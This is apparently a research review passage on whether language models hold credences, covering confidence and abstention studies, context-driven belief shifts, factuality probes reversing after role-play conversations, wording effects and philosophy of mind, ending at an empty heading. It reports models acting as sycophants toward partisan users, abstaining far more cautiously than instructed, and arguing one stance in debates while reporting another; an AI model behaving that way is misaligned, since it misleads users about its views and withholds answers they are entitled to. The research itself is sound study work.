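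They then test whether a rational agent could have held the stated probability as its real belief and made those decisions. The tests don't assume that the model values any particular outcome. Their main condition is

P(decision | stated probability, true state) = P(decision | stated probability)

where the true state is whether the patient is actually ill. The model never learns this, so illness can affect its decision only through the evidence in the description. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered from that evidence about the illness, then knowing who is ill shouldn't help anyone predict its decisions any better.

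Suppose the model states a 60% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them are ill. If it diagnoses the illness in 50 of the 60 ill patients but only 10 of the 40 healthy ones, its decisions reflect information that the 60% figure left out. So that figure can't be the belief behind the decisions, at least if the model is rational in Yamin and colleagues' sense.

Failing this test doesn't show that the model has no credences, because it might have usable ones and report them badly. For example, it might have had a credence of 0.8 for some of these patients and 0.4 for others, made sensible decisions on that basis, and still written "60%" for all of them. Passing doesn't prove much either, since Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass.

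Another of their tests is that a model shouldn't become less likely to choose "ill" over "not ill" as it becomes more confident that patients are ill. A further test is that its stated probability for a given patient should stay about the same when the prompt attaches it to a different task, for example by changing how errors will be scored. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by David Ronayne and others in which over half of the participants failed a test like the second one, so a model that fails it may be no worse than many people to whom we readily attribute beliefs.

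### Confidence in one run and abstention in another

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured how closely confidence in one run matches behaviour in another. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and calculated the models' confidence from their token probabilities, adjusting the temperature as in the latitude experiment. In new runs, they asked the same questions but added a fifth option of not answering. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The new runs used the same weights, questions and four real options, but their text didn't include the model's earlier answer or confidence.

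GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and it tended to decline those it had been less confident about in the first run. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Around that level, raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12. The other models showed the same general pattern.

This could happen without confidence playing any role, if hard questions both lower confidence and lead models to abstain. To check, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o answer every question 20 times with the options in different orders, and measured difficulty by the share of correct answers. Difficulty, subject matter, and how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia each predicted abstention much less well than confidence did.

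Confidence was the best of these predictors. On a scale where 0 means a predictor adds nothing to the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence scored 0.106 for GPT-4o and difficulty scored 0.019. Useful predictors often score low on this scale, but at 0.106, confidence is still far from enough to determine what the model will do with a particular question.

Random sampling can't account for much of the remainder. For every model except DeepSeek, the software always took the highest-scoring token, so GPT-4o should have made nearly the same decisions if the researchers had repeated the run. The text differed between the runs, and adding the warning and the fifth option must have changed the model's calculations in ways that its earlier confidence didn't capture.

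GPT-4o's original choice was still the most probable of the four real options in 82.0% of the later runs, but a different option had overtaken it in nearly a fifth. In two other models, confidence was more strongly correlated across the two runs when the model went on to answer than when it declined. The correlation between the highest confidence in each run was 0.78 for answered questions and 0.61 for declined ones in Qwen 80B, and 0.52 and 0.30 in DeepSeek 671B. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this difference as the model reassessing the options when its confidence is low.

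They also told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Adding GPT-4o's confidence from the original run again helped to predict its decisions, raising the score from 0.105 with the threshold alone to 0.241. But the model was much more cautious than its instructions required. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46%.

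This part of the study also shows why it helps to measure confidence in a separate run. When Kumaran and colleagues took confidence from the same run as the decision, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 when they took it from the original run. The stronger correlation is less informative because the model's probabilities in the decision run already reflected the threshold and the decision to abstain. Measuring everything in one run makes the model look more consistent, much as showing it its earlier answer does.

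The link between confidence and behaviour also depended on wording. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained with GPT-4o's threshold instructions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. When they used the most effective one, Gemma's confidence predicted its abstentions too. If they had tried only the original wording, they might have concluded that Gemma does not use its confidence.

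A correlation between runs doesn't prove that confidence causes the behaviour, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's internal lists of numbers. They worked out how these lists differed between confident and less confident runs, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the largest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the largest shift towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that something in those lists controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined a confident run by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

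Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for confidence based on token probabilities. The two measures were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence is closer to a model's readiness to commit to an answer than to the evidence for it. That would explain why stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model answers than whether the answer is right. But in the abstention study, the prompt that asked for stated confidence showed the model its own earlier answer, so the rating may include some of the inflation that a visible answer produces.

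In all these runs, the question and its four options stayed the same while the instructions around them changed. The results show that part of a model's confidence carries over to a new task without any record of the earlier run. No run tested whether it would carry over equally well if the question were reworded, which is the case that matters most for prompt-dependence.

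## How a long conversation changes a model's answers and internal states

In the experiments with hidden answers, only a few lines of text separated the two questions. Real conversations can run to thousands of words before a user asks for the model's view, and the model may have read whole documents by then. Geng and colleagues tested how this much text affects a model's answers to moral and political questions.

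### Asking before and after

Their experiments have three stages. The model answers a question with no earlier text, completes a task that fills the context, and then answers the same question again. A belief shift is a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y is the answer, and c is the text from the task. In most tests the model chose between two opposing statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter gun control, and the researchers counted how often it switched.

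In the debate task, two models from different families argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one would answer and the other would refuse. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's answer with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words of a political text, such as Marx's *Capital* or Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and summarised it. In the research task, a model searched the web for material about the same texts. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched.

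| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

For every model, doing research changed fewer answers than reading did. Geng and colleagues think this is because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so less of the original text entered the model's context.

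Only GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were tested in persuasion conversations of different lengths, and most of the change in their stated answers came in the early rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long coding sessions, although it measures drift in a model's persona, not its opinions. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted.

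### How much of the shift is chance?

Some answers would have switched without any task in between because of sampling variation. Geng and colleagues don't report a control in which the model answers the question twice with no task in between. A model that picks one of two statements with probability p will switch between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this is 18%, about the same as the rate at which Claude switched after reading.

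AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, cites p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the shifts are not noise, but the relevant test in the paper doesn't rule out that answers switched only because the model was sampled again. The test compares the share of switched answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers makes it positive.

A more convincing result is that GPT-5 switched 72.7% of its answers when another model supplied facts. Resampling alone should switch at most half, since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5. But Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the two models disagreed. If some of GPT-5's first answers were unusual for it, it would tend to return to its usual answers when asked again, even without an argument.

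The direction of the changes is better evidence. After reading, the models' stated answers moved on balance towards the politics of the text, which random changes would not do. Grok 4's changes were also too large and consistent to be noise. In the published figures for the seven conservative texts, it switched an average of 34% of its answers, and its ratings of agreement, from 0 to 100, moved an average of 37 points from where they started.

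After the seven progressive texts, Grok 4 still switched 20% of its answers, but its average rating moved by less than a point. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Geng and colleagues point out that the models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move that way. That may explain why the average ratings changed so little, though movements towards and away from the first answer also cancel out in an average. It doesn't explain why so many answers switched, but ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the switches.

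Chance may matter even more for behaviour. Geng and colleagues measured behaviour by giving models a task and having another model judge which political stance their choices implied. In one task, the model had to approve or deny an applicant at a border checkpoint. Gemini's implied stance switched in 23% to 33% of cases after reading, depending on which of the 14 texts it had read, and in 18% to 32% after research. The rate depended so little on the text that the switches seem to reflect how much Gemini's choices vary anyway.

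*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulates groups of agents that start with assigned stances and see their own recent opinions as the simulation continues. In a control without discussion, the opinions of the GPT-4.1 agents still spread further apart, while those of the Claude Opus 5 agents converged. Without this control, a researcher could have mistakenly attributed such changes to the discussion.

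### New arguments or mere exposure?

Some of the switches may not be context effects, because a debate can contain arguments that the model hadn't considered in its first answer. If models switched because of evidence, facts should change more answers than the views of respected people. They did for Claude, which switched 27.2% of its answers in response to facts and 15.1% in response to respected people's views. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 (72.7% and 64.4%) and absent for GPT-OSS, while DeepSeek switched slightly more often in response to respected people's views (42.2%) than to facts (37.8%). This is only a rough test, because facts rarely settle a moral dilemma and a thoughtful person's opinion can itself be evidence.

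Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a text's overall slant from that of its content on the topic by hiding the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 switched 90% of its answers after reading three conservative texts in full, and still switched 90% when they hid the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that overall slant matters more than content on the topic. However, Grok 4 also switched 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough in this case. Hiding 200 sentences also leaves most of an author's case in place, since they make up only about a twentieth of an 80,000-word book if a sentence averages 20 words.

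The instruction to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document" may also have contributed, because it led the model to write a sympathetic account of the author's views just before answering the political questions. Using an unrelated book of the same length would have shown how much length alone changes the answers, and asking for a critical summary would have shown whether the model was continuing in the author's voice.

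Some drift is a move from a neutral answer to an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations turn by turn and found that the most common changes were from neutral to agreement (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63 cases). When users asked directly for the model's opinion, it typically said at first that an AI has no personal opinions, then gradually gave way. In 51.0% of the direct conversations with a partisan user, the model moved towards that user's side. The rate was lower (36.3%) when users argued their case indirectly, because models conceded the points from the first turn and had little room left to drift.

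Grok 4 received the conservative philosophy texts only in its context, although AIhub describes it as "trained on" them. The shifts therefore wouldn't carry over to a new conversation without saved notes. Geng and colleagues leave open how long the shifts last within the same conversation.

### Measuring "factuality" inside a model

A model's answers might change while its internal representation of the facts stays the same, much as a person can argue for a position without believing it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for this pattern in Gemma 3 27B.

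They wrote yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the list of numbers, h, that a layer produced for the answer word. Every question therefore supplied one example of a true answer and one of a false answer. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a set of numbers v and a constant b for which the score

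φ(q, a) = v · h(q, a) + b

is high when answer a to question q is true and low when it is false. The dot means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding up the results. The list v is the "factuality" direction. They fitted it on 90% of the questions and checked it on the rest.

Their first version failed a simple test. They inserted a short conversation in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. False answers then scored higher than true ones. The direction may have been tracking which reply the conversation called for, which is normally the true one.

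Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted it again with opposite-day versions of the questions included. The new direction had to give "No" the higher score for the question about sound, whether or not the conversation called for false answers. They summarised the results in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the true answer, a⁻ is the false one, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −3. A negative margin means that, taken together, the false answers look more factual than the true ones.

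### Replaying a conversation

The researchers then gave Gemma two long conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers presented the model's replies as Gemma's own.

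The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
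| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers judged accuracy on the consciousness questions by assuming that a model should deny having conscious experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. They added the chakras conversation partly because its correct answers are less ambiguous, and the reversal there was at least as clear.

Replaying another system's script had much the same effect as a real conversation. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping their questions as close as possible to those in the script, the margin reversed again.

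Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as the model's reply to a request for a story, changed very little. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect, but far less than the conversations did. So the reversal seems to depend on the ideas being asserted sincerely in the model's own turns, not just on their presence in the text. This fits the earlier finding that models favour answers placed in their part of a conversation.

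The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and hardly appeared in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Qwen3 14B, but its answers to the consciousness questions were close to chance even with no earlier text, so they could reproduce only the opposite-day result. The evidence comes mainly from two conversations and one model family, so we can't tell how common such reversals are.

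### A change of role or a faulty measure?

Lampinen and colleagues explain the reversal as role-playing, in which the conversation cues a character and the model's internal representations come to fit what that character would treat as true. They had Gemma process a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It would be odd to say that the model gained or lost a conviction each time.

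Adding a single exchange also partly reversed the effect of the chakras conversation. In this exchange, the user reveals that the conversation is an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions then moved substantially back, although it stayed negative. On the role-playing account, the model had switched from playing a guru to playing a critic. Whether such a character could hold credences of its own depends on what kinds of things can hold credences.

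*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) offers some indirect support, based only on models' answers. During debates between models, researchers separately asked each model to rate the original proposition and compared the rating with its stance in the debate. The two matched in only about a third of cases, although the rate varied greatly between pairs of models. A model can therefore argue one position and report another when asked directly in the same conversation.

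Another possibility is that the factuality direction never tracked belief. Logistic regression finds whatever separates true from false answers in its training examples, which here were questions with no earlier text and questions on opposite day. Many features could separate the answers in both, perhaps including whether a knowledgeable assistant would endorse the answer when speaking seriously. In a conversation with a self-declared god, that feature could stop matching whatever the model uses to represent truth, if it has such a thing. The reversal would then show that the measure had stopped working, and the model's belief might not have changed.

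Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning in new contexts. In a separate experiment, they fitted a direction at the point just before the model answers and pushed the model's internal numbers along it. This made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier text, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation.

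*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that in a model's early layers, directions that appear to track truth mostly track whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Truth becomes distinguishable from affirmation only in the middle layers. This problem seems less serious for the measure Lampinen and colleagues used, because they balanced their questions between "Yes" and "No" and the reversal held across the later layers.

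The evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right. Under both, the reversal isn't a lasting change in what the model knows, and the measure can't reliably find a single credence behind the varying answers. Measurements taken inside the model also depend on the prompt, so researchers can't use them to avoid prompt-dependence.

### How the wording of a claim matters

A single sentence can also change an answer, and how much it does so depends on its phrasing. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,458 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, making 65,702 statements. For the claim that London is the capital of France, the versions included:

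- a command: "Remember that London is the capital of France."
- an appeal to authority: "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London."
- a hedged claim: "The capital of France might be London."

They tested 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion weights. After each statement, they asked whether the false answer was right and, separately, whether the true one was. A model followed the context if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one, and it kept to its knowledge if it did the reverse. They left out facts that the model got wrong without the statement. Their measure is

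context-following rate = followed context / (followed context + kept to knowledge)

For example, if a model follows the context on 30 questions, keeps to its knowledge on 50 and gives inconsistent answers on 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance across the models, and hedged claims ranked significantly lower. Some of this is sensible, since a hedged claim is weaker evidence than a flat assertion, and Wikipedia is usually right about capitals. But an emotional appeal such as "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" contains no more evidence than a plain statement, so its extra influence is a context effect.

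Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, but Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Further training to follow instructions usually lowered the rate, but raised it by 10.6% in Qwen3 8B. All of these models are fairly small and older than today's leading models.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, supports the same conclusion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that sycophancy rises as a user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), other researchers found more sycophancy when users presented an opinion as their own than when they attributed it to someone else.

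A prompt's tone can affect whether a model agrees more than the claim itself does. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model would endorse opposing stances on the same topics. On topics prone to sycophancy, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt was framed as a casual chat with a friend, 5% with a neutral framing, and 2% with an expert framing. With the neutral framing, it still endorsed the correct stance on hard facts 100% of the time.

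### Does training explain which answers hold?

In these experiments, answers about basic facts change least, while opinions on moral and political questions and claims about the model's own nature change much more. This may be because training fixes some answers more firmly than others. A model is trained on many consistent statements that Paris is the capital of France, but on conflicting opinions about gun control.

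*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) supports this for factual questions. It uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, and how rarely editors change the entry to estimate how consistently sources state the fact. The two measures were unrelated in a sample of 450 facts. For stable facts, such as who directed a film, frequency in training was the main predictor of whether a model kept its answer when a text contradicted it. For changing facts, such as who is prime minister, consistency may matter more. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) also reports that a fact's popularity is not the best predictor of how easily a text changes the model's answer.

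*Task Matters* (2025) finds that models also keep to their trained knowledge more often when the text contradicting it is less plausible. Even beliefs that come from training can be fragile. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites work by Slocum and others, who implanted false facts through further training. Many of these facts behaved like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

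However, relevance could also explain the contrast in Lampinen and colleagues' results. The answers to their general questions were firmly settled in training, but the questions were also unrelated to the conversations. For example, nobody in the chakras script argued that sound travels through a vacuum. Accuracy on questions about Gemma's identity fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after a script in which the model's character claimed to be a god, which suggests that relevance matters too. Separating the two causes would require comparing a long, sincere conversation that disputes a basic fact with an equally long one that disputes an obscure fact.

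Du and colleagues' results come closer to this, because the statements they used contradicted facts the models had learned, and some models still often accepted the false claim. The effect was more extreme in opposite day, where Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%, although it was following an instruction to answer falsely. So firm training makes an answer more resistant to context, but context can still change it. For moral and political questions, the link to training is still a guess, because these experiments didn't measure how firmly training had settled the answer to each one.

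## Must a degree of belief last, and what in a model could hold it?

Grok 4's political answers shifted after it read conservative books, but the shift would not have carried over to its next conversation without saved notes. Philosophers disagree about what credences are, and whether such a short-lived opinion could be one depends on the answer.

A belief can last without being active. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, Eve's belief that birds are cute is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, perhaps while she watches a sparrow, and a standing belief the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that only a few of an adult's many beliefs can be occurrent at once, so most are standing beliefs. It is harder to say whether a degree of belief has to exist before and after the question that brings it out.

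### Four accounts of credence

Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish mentalist from behaviourist accounts of credence, or degree of belief. For a mentalist, a credence is a real mental state that causes behaviour in combination with how much the person values different outcomes. For example, high confidence in rain and a dislike of getting wet together make someone pick up an umbrella. For a behaviourist, a credence is a construct that an observer derives from the person's choices, and it need not match anything in the person's head.

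Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models have the mentalist sense in mind. If they meant the behaviourist sense, they would look for consistent choices as evidence, but they rely on stated confidence and repeated answers. The researchers also hope that credences will explain how a model works, which a construct derived from its choices couldn't do. And they assume that a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, in a computer instead of a brain.

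The evidence for such states is indirect. Researchers can train a separate network, called a probe, to read a model's internal numbers and predict better than chance whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Keeling and Street accept that this makes it plausible that the model has some attitude towards propositions, but the attitude might not be belief. If a model had desires that happened to match the truth, a probe could succeed just as well. The result also does not show that the attitude comes in degrees.

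On the mentalist view, a credence has to exist long enough to affect what the person does, which could be less than a second. It has to last longer only if the same state explains several actions, such as packing an umbrella at eight and cancelling a picnic at nine. Even those actions don't require a lasting credence, because the person could form the same credence twice from the same memories.

Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Downes quotes, thinks that believing something means having the right pattern of dispositions in behaviour, experience and thought. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, and it can be brief. A glass that existed for only one minute would be fragile for that minute, even if nobody dropped it. But the dispositions that make up a belief have to fit together. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain should be ready to say so however the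 question is worded, to take an umbrella, and to feel a little surprised if it stays dry.

Schwitzgebel counts people with a mixed pattern as in-between cases, such as a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent but treats women as less so. A tendency to say 0.8 to one wording and 0.5 to another is also a mixed pattern, even if nobody ever asks both questions.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that make sense when someone attributes those beliefs to you. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, and must assume that the speaker is mostly right. In a 1974 essay, David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person could determine what that person believes, wants and means. Keeling and Street cite that essay for the mentalist account, so the interpretationist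 and mentalist accounts can overlap.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and some form a shape called a glider that travels across it. Anyone who spots the glider can predict where it will go without calculating every square. On this view, beliefs are real if attributing them makes behaviour easier to predict in the same way.

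This account needs more behaviour than the others. Explaining a single reply of "0.8" by a credence of 0.8 simplifies nothing, because the explanation is as long as the reply. Attributing the credence becomes useful when it also predicts which bets the person takes and what they advise a friend to do. This behaviour has to be coherent and takes time, though perhaps only an hour, but no particular inner state has to last throughout.

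The best-known behaviourist account uses bets, and *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* traces it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Leonard Savage later developed a more general version based on preferences between acts. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ_s cr(s) × u(a, s)

where s is a possible state of the world, cr(s) is the credence in that state, and u(a, s) is the value of what the act would lead to in it. Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one set of credences on which they always prefer the act with the higher expected utility. One of the conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

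The proof concerns preferences that a person has all at once, so the credences don't have to last. But an observer sees a person's choices one at a time and has to assume that the preferences stay the same between choices. With a model, the observer could avoid this assumption by offering each choice in a fresh conversation.

Offering a bet can also interfere with the belief it is meant to measure. A woman who is 95% sure that she won't gamble today would be foolish to bet on it, because placing the bet would make her lose. A bet offered to a model becomes part of the prompt, so it too may change what the researcher wants to measure.

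### A sleeper, a forgetter and a subject who lasts an hour

Three imaginary cases help show how much persistence these accounts require. The verdicts are reconstructions, not the published views of the philosophers above.

Suppose a woman goes to bed 80% confident that her sister will move abroad, and falls into a dreamless sleep. It would be strange to say that she has no credence until morning, since by the same reasoning she would stop believing that she has a sister. A mentalist can say that her brain stores the credence, ready to affect what she does. She is still disposed to say "80%" if someone wakes her and asks. The credence also helps predict what she will do tomorrow, and she would choose the same bets at breakfast as at bedtime.

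So none of the four accounts requires a credence to be active, although the woman's brain has to retain something overnight. A model's weights also retain the results of training while idle between uses, and this idleness doesn't prevent them from holding credences.

Suppose a man forgets each question as soon as he has answered it but keeps the rest of his knowledge, a little like the amnesic patient K.C. If he says 80% whenever someone asks whether a candidate will win an election, he can have one lasting credence under any of the four accounts, because he has lost only his memory of being asked.

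If he says 80% to one wording of a question and 50% to another, his answers are inconsistent, even if he doesn't notice because he has forgotten the first. Like anyone whose degrees of belief are incoherent, he could accept a pair of bets that together lose him money whatever happens, even if he had forgotten the first bet by the time he made the second.

He may instead have had no view before each question and worked out an answer on the spot, as Schwarz thinks survey respondents often do. A mentalist could then attribute two brief credences to him. These needn't contradict each other, since he held them at different times, but he learned nothing in between that would justify the change.

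Imagine a woman who comes into existence with an adult's knowledge, talks for an hour and then ceases to exist. She assigns a claim a probability of 0.8, gives her reasons, accepts some bets on it and turns down others. She seems to meet the conditions of all four accounts despite her short life. If she existed only long enough to give one reply, an interpretationist would have very little to interpret, but a mentalist could still attribute a credence to her.

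Davidson would have objected to this case because of its past rather than how long it lasts. In 1987 he argued that an exact copy of himself, created by lightning in a swamp, would have no thoughts, because it would never have learned its words in the situations that give them meaning. A fresh conversation with a model has a past of a sort, because the model's weights come from training on human writing. It is unclear whether Davidson would have accepted that as the right kind of past.

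If a second woman of this sort has a credence of 0.5 in the same claim, the two women disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. Two conversations with a model would be a similar case if each conversation were a separate subject. But the conversations share the model's weights, and if the weights hold the credence, the case looks more like that of the man who forgets.

### What a model's "I" refers to

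We can't tell from a model's own words which of these comparisons is right. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that "I" in a reply might refer to the model, the service, the session, or a character, and warns against treating the word as proof of a subject with mental states. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan describes telling Claude that he was having a similar conversation with another instance of it in a second window. Claude called the two instances parallel instantiations of the same patterns. Shanahan finds such imagery worth considering but doesn't take it as testimony about an inner life.

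In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "individuation problem" for the task of deciding which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. People who regard a model's mental states as a useful fiction face this problem too, because they still have to decide what the fiction is about. The table lists three possible bearers of mental states and what each would imply for credences. It extends these philosophers' proposals, which don't define inconsistency between credences in this way.

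| Bearer | One credence | A change of mind | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The confidence that training has fixed for a claim, given certain evidence | Further training that alters this confidence | Different answers to equivalent wordings, in the same or separate conversations |
| One conversation | The confidence at a particular point in that conversation | A shift between an earlier and a later turn | Different answers to equivalent wordings within that conversation, with no new evidence in between |
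| A character | The confidence that best explains what the character says and does | A shift while the character remains recognisably the same | Different answers to equivalent wordings from the same character |

### The weights

Keeling and Street (2024) reason that if models have credences, those credences are presumably internal and encoded in the weights. They argue that because the user sets the temperature from outside, it can distort the signs of a credence but not change the credence itself.

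This is a good reason to discount temperature, but it doesn't rule out the conversation. A prompt also comes from outside the model, but so does most of a person's evidence. Someone who reads tomorrow's weather forecast forms a credence that depends on the forecast and is still their own.

The weights could hold conditional credences, meaning degrees of belief given some evidence. They might support a credence of 0.8 in rain given a forecast of storms and 0.1 given a forecast of sunshine, and there would be no conflict. If the probability of "Yes" measured a model's credence (and Keeling and Street doubt that it does), consistency would require

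p(Yes | w, t1) = p(Yes | w, t2)

whenever the texts t1 and t2 ask about the same claim and contain the same evidence. A paraphrase that changes the probability breaks this rule, but a new forecast doesn't.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use a model are not talking to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin report three of his reasons. The abstract model is a mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its beliefs and desires fits.

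Some of these reasons are stronger than others as objections to the view that the weights hold credences. A stored copy of the weights is a physical thing, even though it causes nothing until a computer runs it. A credence that never changed between training runs would be rigid, but it could still be a credence. Variation is the more serious problem, especially when the evidence stays the same.

### One conversation

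Chalmers prefers an entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid settling whether models really believe anything. A system quasi-believes a claim if, from its behaviour, it can be interpreted as believing the claim. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have them, since it can be interpreted as believing that a flat has a certain layout.

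One computer may produce the first reply in a conversation and another the second. If the second computer receives the conversation so far, Chalmers calls its part of the process the successor of the first computer's part, and he compares this relation to memory. A chain of successors forms a thread. In the summary of a talk at Caltech, he describes the systems that people talk to as "thread-bound quasi-agents".

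The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this apparent continuity is an illusion. Keeling and Street quote his example of a ten-exchange conversation in which a different data centre might process each exchange, and only a written record connects them. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states while it processes a token, but he denies that any subject continues from one step to the next.

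Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than a transcript connects the steps. At its 101st token, the model Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the information such links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its internal numbers represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that representation guided the words leading up to the rhyme.

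However, Qasim and colleagues' result limits this reply, because the text and weights are enough to reproduce the cache that stores these links. Beckmann and Butlin accept that services usually rebuild the cache when a conversation moves to another server. The links show that a model's processing of a conversation is much richer than the transcript alone would suggest, but they don't give the conversation a private memory.

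The weights that do the rebuilding matter too. If a service switched models halfway through the couplet, the new model would read the same words but might plan a different ending. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation with two models probably contains two minds, while Chalmers allows one thread to continue through the switch. Suppose the credence in some claim falls from 0.8 to 0.5 at the switch, with no new evidence. On Chalmers's view, the same thread has become less confident, but on Beckmann and Butlin's view, one subject has replaced another.

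Congdon divides threads further, suggesting that if they exist at all, they exist only at the level of single tokens, because software could in principle alternate between two models at every token and still produce coherent text. A bearer that lasted for one token might have a credence in the mentalist sense, but it could never change its mind. Most of what people call reconsidering would then involve a series of different bearers.

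### The character

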